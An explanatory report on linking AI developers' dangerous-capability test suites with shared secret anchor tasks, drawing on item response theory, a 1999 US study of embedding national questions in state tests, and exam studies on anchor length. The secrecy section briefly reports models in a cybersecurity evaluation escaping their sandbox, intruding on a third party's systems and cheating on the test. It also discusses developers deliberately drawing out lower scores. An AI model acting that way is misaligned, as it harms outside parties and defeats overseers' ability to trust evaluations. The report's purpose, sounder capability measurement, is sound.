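# Shared secret anchor tasks in AI developers' dangerous-capability test suites

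## What anchor tasks are and how they link two test suites

AI developers test their most capable models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. These tests make up a developer's dangerous-capability suite and mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the underlying question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish.

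Each developer assembles its own suite, so scores from different companies can't be compared directly. One way to relate them is to use anchor tasks, which appear unchanged in two or more suites. Every participating developer's models attempt these tasks, so the results show how hard one suite is relative to another. The set of anchor tasks is the anchor block, the suite that receives it is the host suite, and the tasks that a developer shares with nobody are its own tasks. In educational testing, putting results from different tests on one scale is called linking, and specialists have long used shared questions to do it. The SAT, the American university admissions test, began using them in 1941 (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). The anchor block would also be secret, so that no developer could train a model on it or prepare for it.

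### How far the suites differ

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had disclosed by November 2025. In cybersecurity, Anthropic used 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, OpenAI used its own challenges and five network scenarios, and xAI relied on public benchmarks. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed no dangerous-capability tests. In biology, Anthropic and Google both drew on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory work, and OpenAI used one part of it, ProtocolQA. But Google ran ProtocolQA as multiple choice, while OpenAI had turned it into open-ended questions. For linking, these are two different tasks, because guessing earns marks only on the multiple-choice version.

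By September 2026 the suites overlapped more, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI added two more public benchmarks and two internal ones, and Anthropic added OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Both cards also list a test called AAV capsid packaging prediction, which concerns the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, but the two tests may not use the same data.

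Having two public benchmarks in common does not necessarily give two test suites a good anchor block. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI had also changed the scoring slightly since its previous card, and it suspects that exposure to historical vulnerabilities inflated the result.

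The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores below one already judged safe enough to release. The developer can infer that the new model is also safe enough only if both models faced comparable tests. If the older model belongs to another company and was tested on a different suite, the developer has no basis for that inference. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers may implement and score even the same benchmark inconsistently.

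### Why equal percentages can hide unequal capability

Suppose developer A's model solves 73% of A's tasks and developer B's model solves 73% of B's tasks. If B's tasks are harder, B's model is more capable, but readers can't tell that from the percentages.

The same thing happens inside a single suite. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%. It scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, where the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. On the raw scores, the lower percentage was therefore the stronger performance relative to experts. However, the model often refused to answer on the tacit-knowledge test, and counting refusals as successes raises its score there to 90%, above the baseline.

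Human baselines help somewhat in comparing the difficulty of two test suites, but developers recruit different experts and set different standards. An anchor block would measure the difference in difficulty directly, using the models' own scores.

### The anchor design

Moses lists several ways to collect data that can link two tests. The simplest is to give both tests to the same people. For AI developers, that would mean running B's model on A's confidential suite, often using a version without safety training that B would never release. Few companies would share either the model or the suite. Another way is to assign people at random to one test or the other, so that the two groups have equal ability on average, but nobody can assign models to developers at random.

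In what the testing literature calls the "non-equivalent groups with anchor test" design, one group takes test X, a different group takes test Y, and both take a common set of questions, the anchor. The groups may differ in ability by any amount. Because both groups answer the same anchor questions, a gap between their anchor scores reflects their difference in ability. After accounting for that gap, the remaining difference between their scores on X and Y reflects how much the tests differ in difficulty. The design requires assumptions about how the first group would have done on Y and the second on X, which nobody observed.

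Internal anchors sit within the host test and count towards its score, while external anchors form a separate block that has its own time limit and does not count. Moses reports that internal anchors usually correlate better with the test as a whole but are more prone to position and context effects, which are changes in a task's difficulty caused by where it comes in a test or by what surrounds it. Test takers who can tell which block is the external anchor may not try hard on it, which biases the link, so testing programmes disguise the block.

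If anchors counted towards a dangerous-capability suite's score, the developer's published result would change when the anchors were added, and its older results would no longer be comparable with new ones. External anchors leave the suite's score unchanged and are easier for an outside body to run separately. But because they form a separate block, a developer can recognise them, and a model possibly can too.

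Anchors should resemble the suites they link. The usual advice is to make them a miniature of the test, with the same content and a similar average difficulty, and long enough to be reliable (a traditional minimum is 20 questions or a fifth of the test). Suppose two cyber suites both mix web attacks with attacks on whole networks, but are linked only by web tasks. A model that is strong at web attacks and weak at network attacks will do well on the anchors, so its overall ability will be overestimated. When it then does badly on its developer's network tasks, those tasks will wrongly be rated as very hard.

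### One scale for ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale. The simplest member has one parameter per task and goes back to the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability of the model under test and b is the difficulty of the task. The model's chance of success depends only on the difference between them. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time; when θ exceeds b by 1, it succeeds 73% of the time. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A success rate of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

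Because only differences matter, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Each developer therefore has to choose a zero, and a natural choice is the average difficulty of its own tasks. The whole problem arises because A's zero and B's zero are different points.

IRT is already used in AI evaluation. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, fitted an IRT model to data as different as graduate-level science questions and games of Wordle, and found the Wordle items generally harder and more varied in difficulty. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) used a simulation to compare IRT with plain averages when systems attempt different, incomplete sets of tasks. As the gaps in the data and the spread of difficulty grew, the rank correlation with the true order fell from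 1.000 to 0.242 for plain averages but stayed at 0.993 or above for IRT. The paper calls for validation on real data.

However, no version of IRT can place two suites on a common scale if they share no tasks and no models, because the data then don't determine the distance between the two scales' zero points.

### A worked example

Developers A and B each run one model many times on every task. Each developer estimates the model's ability from only its own tasks, then uses that estimate to place ten shared anchors on its own scale.

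On each of developer A's own tasks, the logarithm of the model's odds of success (the log-odds) equals θ − b, where b is the task's difficulty. A sets its scale so that b averages zero over these tasks, so their average log-odds equals θ, which comes to 1.0. On the anchors, the average log-odds is 0.8. This must equal 1.0 minus the anchors' average difficulty, so their average difficulty is 0.2 on A's scale.

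B follows the same steps. Its model also comes out at 1.0, but the model's average on the anchors is 1.6, which puts the anchors at −0.6 on B's scale.

The ten anchor tasks are the same in both suites, so they must appear 0.8 logits easier at B because B's zero lies 0.8 logits higher than A's. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (Fischer, Rohm and colleagues, 2021) describes the correction as mean/mean linking. This method subtracts the average anchor difficulty on the scale being moved from the average on the other scale, then adds the difference to every value on the scale being moved. Here the shift is 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8.

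| | A's scale | B's scale | B after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of own tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average difficulty of anchors | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ability of the developer's model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Two models that looked identical now stand at 1.0 and 1.8. The formula gives their expected success rates on an anchor of average difficulty. For A's model it is σ(1.0 − 0.2) = σ(0.8), or 69%. For B's it is σ(1.8 − 0.2) = σ(1.6), or 83%. B's model does better on the identical tasks, as it should if it is the more capable. (Real anchors vary in difficulty, which pulls the average rates towards the middle. If half of them sat one logit above the average and half one logit below, the rates would be about 65% and 79%.)

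The link also yields testable predictions. B's average task has a difficulty of 0.8 on the common scale, so A's model should solve about 55% of tasks that hard. B's model should solve about 86% of tasks as hard as A's average.

The agreement with the anchor rates only checks the arithmetic. With one model per developer, the linked gap of 0.8 is the difference between the two anchor results, 1.6 minus 0.8, because each developer's own tasks cancel out. Those tasks become useful when each developer has tested several models. The anchors then fix the distance between the scales once, and each developer's own tasks distinguish its models far more finely than ten anchors could. A later model that takes only its developer's suite can still be placed on the common scale, provided the task difficulties don't change.

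Other methods use the same information differently. A custodian (the body that holds the anchors) could fix the anchors' difficulties at their values on A's scale and estimate everything else for B with those values held fixed. It could give more weight to the anchors whose difficulty it knows more precisely, or fit both suites in one joint calculation. When Fischer and colleagues simulated all of these methods with small pools of questions, the joint calculation often failed to converge and the rest performed about equally well, so the choice among the rest seems secondary.

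The choice of IRT model may matter more. The one-parameter version assumes that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply, so on a given set of tasks the number of successes determines the ability estimate. Richer versions let tasks differ in how sharply they do this, so two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out. Developers that wanted a common scale would have to agree on the IRT model beforehand and release results task by task, at least for the anchors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for such releases on general grounds.

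### What the link assumes

Equating, the strongest kind of link, lets people use scores from two tests interchangeably. Moses gives six requirements for it, among them that the tests measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Two editions of the SAT can come close to meeting these requirements because one organisation builds both to one specification, but two companies' dangerous-capability suites cannot. Anchor tasks could offer a weaker link, which would be valid only to the extent that three assumptions are true.

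The anchors must measure the same thing in both suites. In the example, the 0.8 is a difference in the skill the anchors require, and it carries over to the rest of the suites only if each developer's own tasks require the same skill. One rule of thumb in educational testing is that two different tests should correlate at 0.866 or more before anyone aligns their scales, since at that level knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Checking the correlation requires test takers who have done both tests, which developers lack. Running a few openly available models on both suites might provide a rough check.

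The test conditions must also match, which is probably the hardest assumption to meet for AI systems. A model's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, and on how many attempts and how much computing it gets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% (tokens are the units of text a model processes). The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* recounts that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. The post also quotes Anthropic's remark that its scores "are not directly comparable" to those of METR,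 a nonprofit evaluator.

Such differences directly affect the link. Suppose that B's model were exactly as capable as A's and solved 69% of the anchors on the first try, but that B allowed two tries and counted the better one. If the tries were independent, B would record 90%. The link would then place B's model 1.4 logits above A's, a larger gap than the real one in the worked example. Both developers would therefore need to use the same scaffold, budget and scoring rule, at least for the anchors. This can conflict with the purpose of the suites, because a developer testing for dangerous capabilities wants the setup that gets the best performance from its own model, and a shared setup may suit some models less well than others.

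Finally, the anchors must be equally unfamiliar to both developers' models. If the tasks, their answers or close copies get into B's training data, B's model will score higher on the anchors without being more capable, and the link will overestimate its ability.

### Secrecy, and whether anyone has adopted such a block

Developers keep anchor tasks secret mainly so that the models being tested won't have seen them. A leaked anchor shifts every result that relies on the link between the two suites, whereas a leaked task from a developer's own suite distorts only that developer's score.

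Secrecy also guards against a developer that wants its model to look weak. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test can bring costly safeguards or a delayed release. A developer that knew which tasks were the anchors could try less hard to draw out its model's ability on them while testing its own tasks as usual. The link between the suites would then make the model look less capable than it is. School tests disguise their anchor questions to prevent a similar lack of effort, though there the cause is students' indifference.

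Keeping tasks out of training data may not be enough to keep them secret from models that can act on computers. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also need to protect their held-out tests from developers, just as developers need to protect their models, and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly.

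As of December 2026, there is no known public document in which a developer group, a government institute or a law adopts or proposes a secret block of tasks shared by several developers' dangerous-capability suites. A confidential arrangement could still exist, so the lack of public documents is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for an open standard.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report their chemical and biological tests but leaves the choice of tasks to them. METR runs one suite on many companies' models itself, so it does not need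 to link different suites. When it changed its testing software, it tested models again under the new setup.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook comes closest to describing an anchor block. It recommends that anyone comparing two systems keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance. It also advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Together, these recommendations cover most of the specifications for an anchor block. But the playbook addresses outside evaluators who run their own tests, and it does not propose adding common tasks to developers' own suites.

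## The 1999 US study of embedding national questions in state tests

In 1998 the US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether states could put questions from a national test inside their own, differing tests and use them to give each student a nationally comparable score. A Council committee concluded in *Embedding Questions* (1999) that, for the most part, they could not.

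This is the closest precedent for a shared anchor block in institutional structure. Each state designed its own test, ran it in its own schools and had an interest in the results, and a long tradition of local control made it hard to replace all the tests with one.

The request grew out of a political dispute over President Clinton's 1997 proposal for Voluntary National Tests in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics. Many people thought that children already sat enough tests. Congress first asked the National Research Council whether statistics alone could put the existing tests on one scale. The Council's report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that the tests were too diverse. Some of its evidence came from attempts to link state results to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that tests samples of students and reports on a scale from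 0 to 500. Four states used versions of the same commercial test, which the publisher had already put on a common scale. Yet when a researcher matched each state's results to its NAEP results, a score of 56 on the commercial test corresponded to 254 NAEP points in one state and 274 in another.

Policy makers accepted that conclusion and asked whether they could "sprinkle" a few national questions into the state tests instead. Achieve, an independent policy organisation, had begun developing such a scheme but abandoned it after considering how to select the questions and fit them into different tests.

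The new committee wanted to estimate, from a student's answers to part of a national test, the score that student would have got on the whole test. This differs somewhat from the purpose of an anchor block. The committee accepted the earlier conclusion about statistical linking and concentrated on embedded questions that would produce a score by themselves. Its findings are therefore more relevant to how well borrowed questions work inside another organisation's test than to the arithmetic of linking.

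### Three designs

The committee's chapter *Three Designs for Embedding* compares three schemes with the obvious alternative of giving every student both tests in full.

In the "double-duty" design, a state writes the specification for its own test and looks for the commercial national test that comes closest to it. State staff then pick out the national questions that match the state's curriculum and write new ones for whatever the national test omits. Every student takes the whole national test under its publisher's standard conditions and answers the state's extra questions separately, at about the same time of year. All the national questions count towards the national score. The state score combines the matching national questions with the state's extra ones.

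More than 20 states already worked this way. The national test stays whole and separate, so its scores are about as good as they would be otherwise. But states can compare scores only if they choose the same national test, and the country had no single one. NAEP could not serve as that test, because each student in its sample answers too few questions to receive a reliable score. The method also saves less time the more a state's curriculum differs from the national test. Once some national questions count towards a state score that schools are under pressure to raise, teachers have a reason to coach students for them, which can inflate the national score too.

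The "NAEP-blocks" design saves more time by using only part of a national test. NAEP divides its questions into short timed blocks. Under this design, every student in a state would take the same three blocks, each with its own time limit, either at the start of the state test or separately at around the same time. States could not add or drop questions. They would follow NAEP's rules on calculators and on which students to include, and would test near the middle of NAEP's season. Each student's estimated NAEP score and achievement level would be based on the NAEP questions alone, while the state would calculate its own score as usual, with or without those questions. This design is close to what educational testing calls an external anchor.

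The three blocks would add 45 to 75 minutes of testing per student and still give a poor estimate of each student's score. The committee cited a study of eighth-grade mathematics in which the 95% interval for one student's estimated score spanned 70 points, or about two standard deviations of scores across a whole grade. NAEP sorts students into four levels. With an interval that wide, about 70% would be placed in the correct level, 14% in a level too low and 16% in a level too high.

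The 70 points come from a study of four states' own tests, not from embedded blocks. According to *Uncommon Measures*, McLaughlin predicted students' NAEP scores from their scores on those tests. The prediction introduced an error with a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points, and NAEP's own measurement error added 9 or 10 in three of the four states. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 16 and 9 make about 18, which gives a 95% interval about 72 points wide. Measurement error alone would give an interval 35 to 39 points wide. Blocks taken under exactly NAEP's conditions might therefore give more precise scores than the committee's figure suggests, although NAEP's statisticians also use background information about students that would not belong in an individual score.

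The design has other weaknesses. NAEP's developers do not design each block to represent the whole assessment, and even three together may be unbalanced. Students who take the blocks first know that a long test will follow, which may affect their answers. NAEP's 1986 reading results had already shown that small changes in a test's layout and timing can matter. If states used secret blocks, teachers could start preparing students for those questions, which would make NAEP's national trends look better than they should. If states used published blocks instead, some students might already know the questions.

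The "item-bank" design gives states the most freedom. A central body estimates the difficulty of a large stock of questions from a national sample of students, then offers the questions to states. Each state picks as many as it likes, usually those that suit its curriculum, and scatters them through its test or inserts them as a block. Each state also sets the date, the time limits and the permitted aids. The states have only the stock of questions and the estimated difficulties in common, and two states might choose entirely different questions. A national score would come from the chosen questions, perhaps combined with the state's own. To calculate it, a state would have to try out the whole test elsewhere a year ahead or wait months for its results.

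The committee judged this design "very poorly suited" to producing comparable scores. It has most of the weaknesses of the NAEP-blocks design and some others. For example, if one state uses a question in March and another uses it in late April, teachers in the second state may hear about it in time to coach their students.

### Free choice and short tests

The most serious fault of the item bank is that letting each state choose its own questions biases the scores even when nobody cheats. Each question's estimated difficulty is an average over students who have followed many different curricula. These estimates suit a particular state only if its choice of questions is unrelated to what it teaches, but under this design the state chooses questions to match what it teaches.

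The one-parameter model from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose every question in the bank has a national difficulty of 0 and a state's students have an overall ability of 0. Because of what the state's schools teach, half the questions are 0.5 logits easier for these students than the national figure and half are 0.5 logits harder. On the whole bank, the students would solve about 50% and receive the correct score of 0. If the state embeds only questions on topics its schools teach, the students will solve σ(0.5), or 62%. The scoring formula still assigns those questions a difficulty of 0, so it estimates the students' ability as 0.5.

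If states can choose which national questions to include, schools may also shift teaching time from topics their state left out to those it included. This would make the included questions easier than their estimated difficulty and the excluded ones harder.

Even a fair selection of questions measures proficiency less accurately when it is short. As the chapter *Environment for Embedding* explains, a test covers only a sample of a subject, and the embedded questions are only a sample of the test. Students with the same overall proficiency do well on different questions, so a student's score depends partly on which questions are selected, especially when there are few of them. A short selection may also match the curriculum better in some states than in others, which would distort state averages as well as individual scores.

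Omitting material from the selection can reverse a conclusion. Without the computation section, Iowa's eighth-grade mathematics scores rose until the early 1990s and then stayed roughly level, but with it they fell steadily after a peak in 1991. Question format can matter even more. In one subject of NAEP's 1990 state assessment, 78% of students would have reached the "basic" level or higher based on the multiple-choice questions, but only 3% based on the questions that required long written answers. A common block made up mostly of one format could therefore badly misrepresent a test that mixes formats.

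### Stakes and test dates

Two states can give the same questions under the same rules and still get scores that mean different things. For example, students in one state might need a certain score to graduate, while students in the other never see their results. The National Research Council's committee expected the second group to try less hard, so students with the same score in the two states would differ in how much they know. High stakes can also lead teachers to prepare students for the particular questions instead of the subject, which raises scores by more than it raises students' knowledge of the subject.

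*Raising the Stakes of Test Administration* (Kiplinger and Linn, 1993) reports an earlier trial in Georgia that placed 17 published NAEP mathematics questions in the state's eighth-grade test of May 1992. To save time, about half of the 80,836 students answered the first nine questions and the rest answered the last eight. Kiplinger and Linn compared the results with those of Georgia's students on the same questions in the 1990 NAEP, which had no consequences for schools. Scores on the first nine questions were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the state test. Scores on the last eight were 0.04 lower, which was not a significant difference.

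Kiplinger and Linn concluded that stakes at Georgia's level would not raise NAEP results by much. The trial can't settle this, because Georgia's students did not receive their own scores (the consequences fell on schools and districts) and the 1992 students had had two or three more months of teaching. The effect of context was also about as large as the effect attributed to stakes. Average scores on the same questions differed by 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations depending on which subjects came before them in the test booklet. The largest fall on any question, 8 percentage points, was on one that had moved from tenth place to first. However, the percentages of correct answers on the 17 questions correlated at 0.97 between the two settings, so questions that were hard in NAEP were generally hard in the state test too. This is encouraging for an anchor block, although a high correlation does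 not rule out a shift that affects all the questions equally.

Stakes may do more harm over several years, as teachers adapt to a test. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared trends on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024 and found that state scores outpaced NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. If the gap grew at that rate for a decade, a link made at the start would be off by a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes, because some of the gap may reflect real progress in skills that only the state tests measure.

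Testing on different dates introduces a simpler bias, because children learn during the school year. NAEP's testing season lasts three months, and the committee calculated that a three-month difference in test dates could change a state's average reading score by up to 16 points. In the 1998 fourth-grade results, 16 points separated Massachusetts, in 5th place, from Arkansas, in 31st. A later date also gives teachers and students more time to find out what is on the test.

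### What the committee concluded

The final chapter of the National Research Council's report presents the committee's three conclusions. First, embedding part of a national test will not give valid, reliable and comparable scores for individual students if the embedded part differs substantially from the whole test in content, format or administration, or if the state and national programmes differ in ways that change how students respond. Second, a national test that produces individual scores can provide a common measure if every state gives the whole test under the same standard conditions. States can then reuse some of its questions for their own scores, as in the double-duty design. Third, embedding appears to save time but is often complex and burdensome in practice, and it may compromise the security of the questions.

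The committee declined to recommend ways of making partial embedding work. It thought some obstacles would be easy to remove, such as by moving a state's test to NAEP's dates, but warned that differences in how states use the scores, in students' motivation and in test security "could prove insurmountable".

### Results for groups

The committee did not decide whether embedding could give valid national scores for groups, such as schools, districts or whole states. It had little time and little data for this question, and there were arguments on both sides.

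Averaging over many students removes errors that differ randomly from one student to the next. Some have a bad day and others a good one, and across a district these roughly cancel out. Testers can also give different students different parts of the national test, so that the group as a whole covers all of it. NAEP itself works like this. However, averaging does nothing about errors that all the students in a group share. Suppose that each student's score has an independent random error with standard deviation s, and that some feature of the state's testing shifts every score by B points. The typical error in the average of n students is then

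√(B² + s²/n)

With s at 20 points and 10,000 students, the random part of the error falls to 0.2 points. If the state tests three months late and B is 16 points, the error stays at 16 points however many students take part.

The chapter *Common Measures for Purposes Other Than Individual Scores* gives the exclusion of students as another example. Most states let local committees or schools decide which students with limited English to leave out of the test, and in some states, such as California and New Mexico, these students made up more than 20% of the total. A state that excludes more of them will tend to have a higher average, regardless of what its schools achieve.

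The National Research Council's committee did see promise in using embedded questions for a more modest purpose, comparing how hard states' standards are to meet. In one state 84% of students met the standard for eighth-grade mathematics, and in another 13% did, which raised the suspicion that the standards differed more than the students. Louisiana had investigated its own standards by including published blocks of NAEP questions in a field trial for a new state test. This put both sets of questions on one scale, and the researchers judged the state's standards to be at least as hard to meet as NAEP's. The committee considered such comparisons feasible because they need only show that two standards are equally hard to meet, not that the tests measure the same thing or that students who do well on one would do well on the other.

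Louisiana's trial is probably the report's most relevant result for AI developers. It used shared questions to compare the difficulty of two tests, which is the first thing an anchor block has to do.

Later research on groups gives some grounds for optimism. In *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018) put the average scores of American school districts on one scale without embedding any questions. They took each state's average from NAEP and used the state's own test only to place its districts above or below that average. They checked the results against NAEP's separate figures for up to 20 large urban districts. The typical error was about 4 points, and the correlation was 0.95. They considered this accurate enough to study national patterns but too coarse for fine distinctions between districts in different states. Some of the largest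 errors were in Atlanta in 2009, when there was systematic cheating on the state test. In *Aggregate-Level Test-Scale Linking*, Moses and Dorans (2021) criticised the method for combining tests that measured different abilities and that states gave under different conditions and used in different ways.

An anchor block would give AI results the same structure, with developers in place of states and each developer's models in place of districts.

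Federal policymakers meanwhile turned to NAEP as a separate check on state tests. Education Week (2001) described a plan to make states eligible for rewards only if NAEP results confirmed the progress on their own tests. After the No Child Left Behind Act, *An Agenda for NAEP Validity Research* also anticipated a greater role for NAEP in the states.

### How far a developer resembles a state

An AI developer resembles a state in the ways that worried the committee most. It decides when and how its tests run, chooses content to suit its own purposes, and has a stake in the result. But a developer may prefer a low score, so if it could choose from a bank of common tasks, it might pick those its model does badly on. The model's capability would then look too low rather than too high. A fixed block of tasks that no developer can alter is better than a bank for the same reason.

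Scaffolds resemble the accommodations that schools make for students with disabilities. A blind student needs a mathematics test in Braille or read aloud, because the ordinary version would not measure the student's mathematical ability. But if states grant different accommodations, their results are not comparable. A developer can similarly argue that a test won't measure its model's capabilities unless the model has particular tools, and a custodian would have to decide which tools to allow.

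In other respects, a model is easier to test than a student. It doesn't tire, and a developer can start each task in a fresh session so nothing carries over from the previous one. That should remove most of the position effects found in schools, though not the effects of different tools, instructions or budgets. A finished model also doesn't learn between March and May, as a child does. Test dates would still matter, because a developer that tests later has more time to improve its scaffold, and the tasks have more time to leak.

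A developer can also run a model on the same task hundreds of times, which nearly eliminates random variation between runs. The result is then as stable as the average of a large group, but it still reflects one test taker's strengths and weaknesses on those particular tasks. Suppose a model's log-odds on each anchor typically differ by 1 logit from what its general ability would predict, independently from task to task. With ten anchors, the resulting error in its average is about 1/√10, or 0.3 logits, and the error in the gap between two such models is about 0.45 logits, compared with a gap of 0.8 in the previous section's worked example. Reducing this error requires more anchors rather than more runs, and experiments with school exams give some guidance on how many anchors a link needs.

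The largest difference may be how hard it is to give a second full test. States wanted to embed questions because they could not ask children to sit two full tests. For a developer, a second test takes computing power and staff time, which can be considerable for long tasks but are easier to obtain than children's time. The committee endorsed giving a complete common test under standard conditions and counting some of the results twice. This may be more practical for AI developers than it was for schools, and it would avoid the problems of a short and unrepresentative selection. However, a complete test would expose more secret tasks to every developer that ran it, and developers would still have a stake in the results.

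## Exam experiments on how many anchors are enough

Experiments with real exams suggest that an anchor block can often be shorter than the traditional minimum of 20 questions or a fifth of the test if the two groups of test takers have similar ability and find the same questions hard. Two AI companies' models may differ in both ways. The number of anchors they need depends mainly on how much the gap between the models varies from task to task.

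### The Cambridge study of 1,000 exams

*The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) compared 69 methods of linking two tests, using candidates' answers to 1,000 real exams. Each exam had at least 5,000 candidates, and about two-thirds covered mathematics or science. Benton and Carroll both work for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, whose exam boards set the exams.

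Every candidate had answered every question, so Benton and Carroll could check each method's results against the full data. For each exam, they picked some questions at random as anchors and divided the rest between two shorter tests, X and Y, which both included the anchors. They used the full data to work out which score on Y matched each score on X. They then applied each method using only one group's answers to X and another group's answers to Y. Two AI developers would be in much the same position, since each sees only its own models' results.

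The researchers varied the number of candidates per test from 50 to 2,000, the anchors' share of each test from 18% to 40% of the marks, and the difference in ability between the groups. To create the widest gap, they found a mark that about half the candidates had gained, then put those who gained it in one group and everyone else in the other. These groups differed by 0.8 standard deviations on average. Assigning half the candidates at random narrowed the gap to 0.4, and assigning all of them at random closed it. The researchers combined five sample sizes, four anchor lengths and three gaps to make 60 scenarios.

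The table gives the average error of the best method in each scenario where anchors made up 25% of the marks. Errors are percentages of the maximum mark.

| Candidates per test | Random groups | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.40 |

Going from 50 candidates to 2,000 cut the error by almost four-fifths when the groups were random, but only by half when the gap between them was widest. This is probably because the anchors have almost nothing to correct when the groups are equal. When the groups differ, the size of the gap has to be estimated from the anchors, and extra candidates don't make a few questions more representative of the whole test.

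Anchor length also mattered more when the groups differed. For 2,000 candidates per test and the widest gap between groups, one common method, frequency estimation, had a median error of 6.5% with the shortest anchors and 3.3% with the longest. With random groups, the error was about 0.5%, and anchor length changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When there were only 50 candidates and the gap was widest, longer anchors lowered the error less, from 8.1% to 6.8%.

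Frequency estimation assumes that candidates with the same anchor score would do equally well on the rest of the test, whichever group they come from. But a short anchor is a noisy measure. A candidate from the stronger group who scores badly on it has probably been unlucky and will do better on the other questions than a candidate from the weaker group with the same score. The method therefore underestimates the gap between the groups. Benton and Carroll found this bias in many older methods and much less in those that use IRT.

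They suggest defaulting to the partial credit model, which extends the one-parameter model to questions worth several marks. Changing the sample size, the gap or the anchor length often moved its error by a percentage point or less. Richer IRT models did slightly better with at least 500 candidates and unequal groups, but they sometimes failed badly with 50 or 100, and AI developers have far fewer models than that to test.

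The anchors in this study were short by the traditional standard. The tests averaged 17 to 20 questions, so the anchors ranged from roughly three to eight questions. Even with the widest gap, the best method's average error was 1.4%, or about half a mark on a typical test.

The setting was favourable, though. Benton and Carroll drew the anchors from the same exam as the other questions, and every candidate saw them in the same place in the same paper. No anchor had leaked to one group, and no candidate used a calculator that the rules prohibited. The results therefore show how well a few anchors work when the main problem is the small number of questions and candidates. Comparing two companies' suites would add differences in content and test conditions.

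### Where the rule of 20 comes from

*IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 2025), a teaching module first published in 1991, calls it "a good rule of thumb" that the anchors should be at least 20% as long as the test, but cites no source for the figure. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1971 work by Coffman, who recommended 20 shared questions or a fifth of the test, whichever was more. Other writers credit Angoff's *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984), which collected working methods from scattered sources and first appeared as a handbook chapter in 1971.

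The rule thus seems to have begun as practical advice, and the experiments came later. Weber and colleagues found only a few such experiments. In 1988 Hills and others linked tests that each had 45 unique questions, and found that ten anchors worked well but five did not. Yang and Houang reported in 1996 that 12, 20 and 30 anchors gave similar results in a 60-question test. In *Exploring Alternative Test Form Linking Designs With Modified Equating Sample Size*, Wang, Qian and Lee (2013) halved the number of anchors in a large testing programme and cut the number of people answering each anchor from about 2,000 to 1,000. Together, these changes had no practical effect on the link.

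There is decent evidence that 20 anchors are enough for ordinary exams, and some evidence that ten or twelve are. There is little evidence that 20 is a threshold.

In a 1986 simulation, the psychometrician David Vale found that two common questions were enough for an accurate link. Yet Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, found that bias tended to grow as anchors got shorter. In their data, frequency estimation was among the methods less sensitive to anchor length, while in the Cambridge study it was very sensitive when the groups differed widely. The size of the ability gap may explain that difference, since the Cambridge researchers found that length hardly mattered when the groups were random. Vale's result needs another explanation, which lies in how anchors produce error.

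### The error from the choice of anchors

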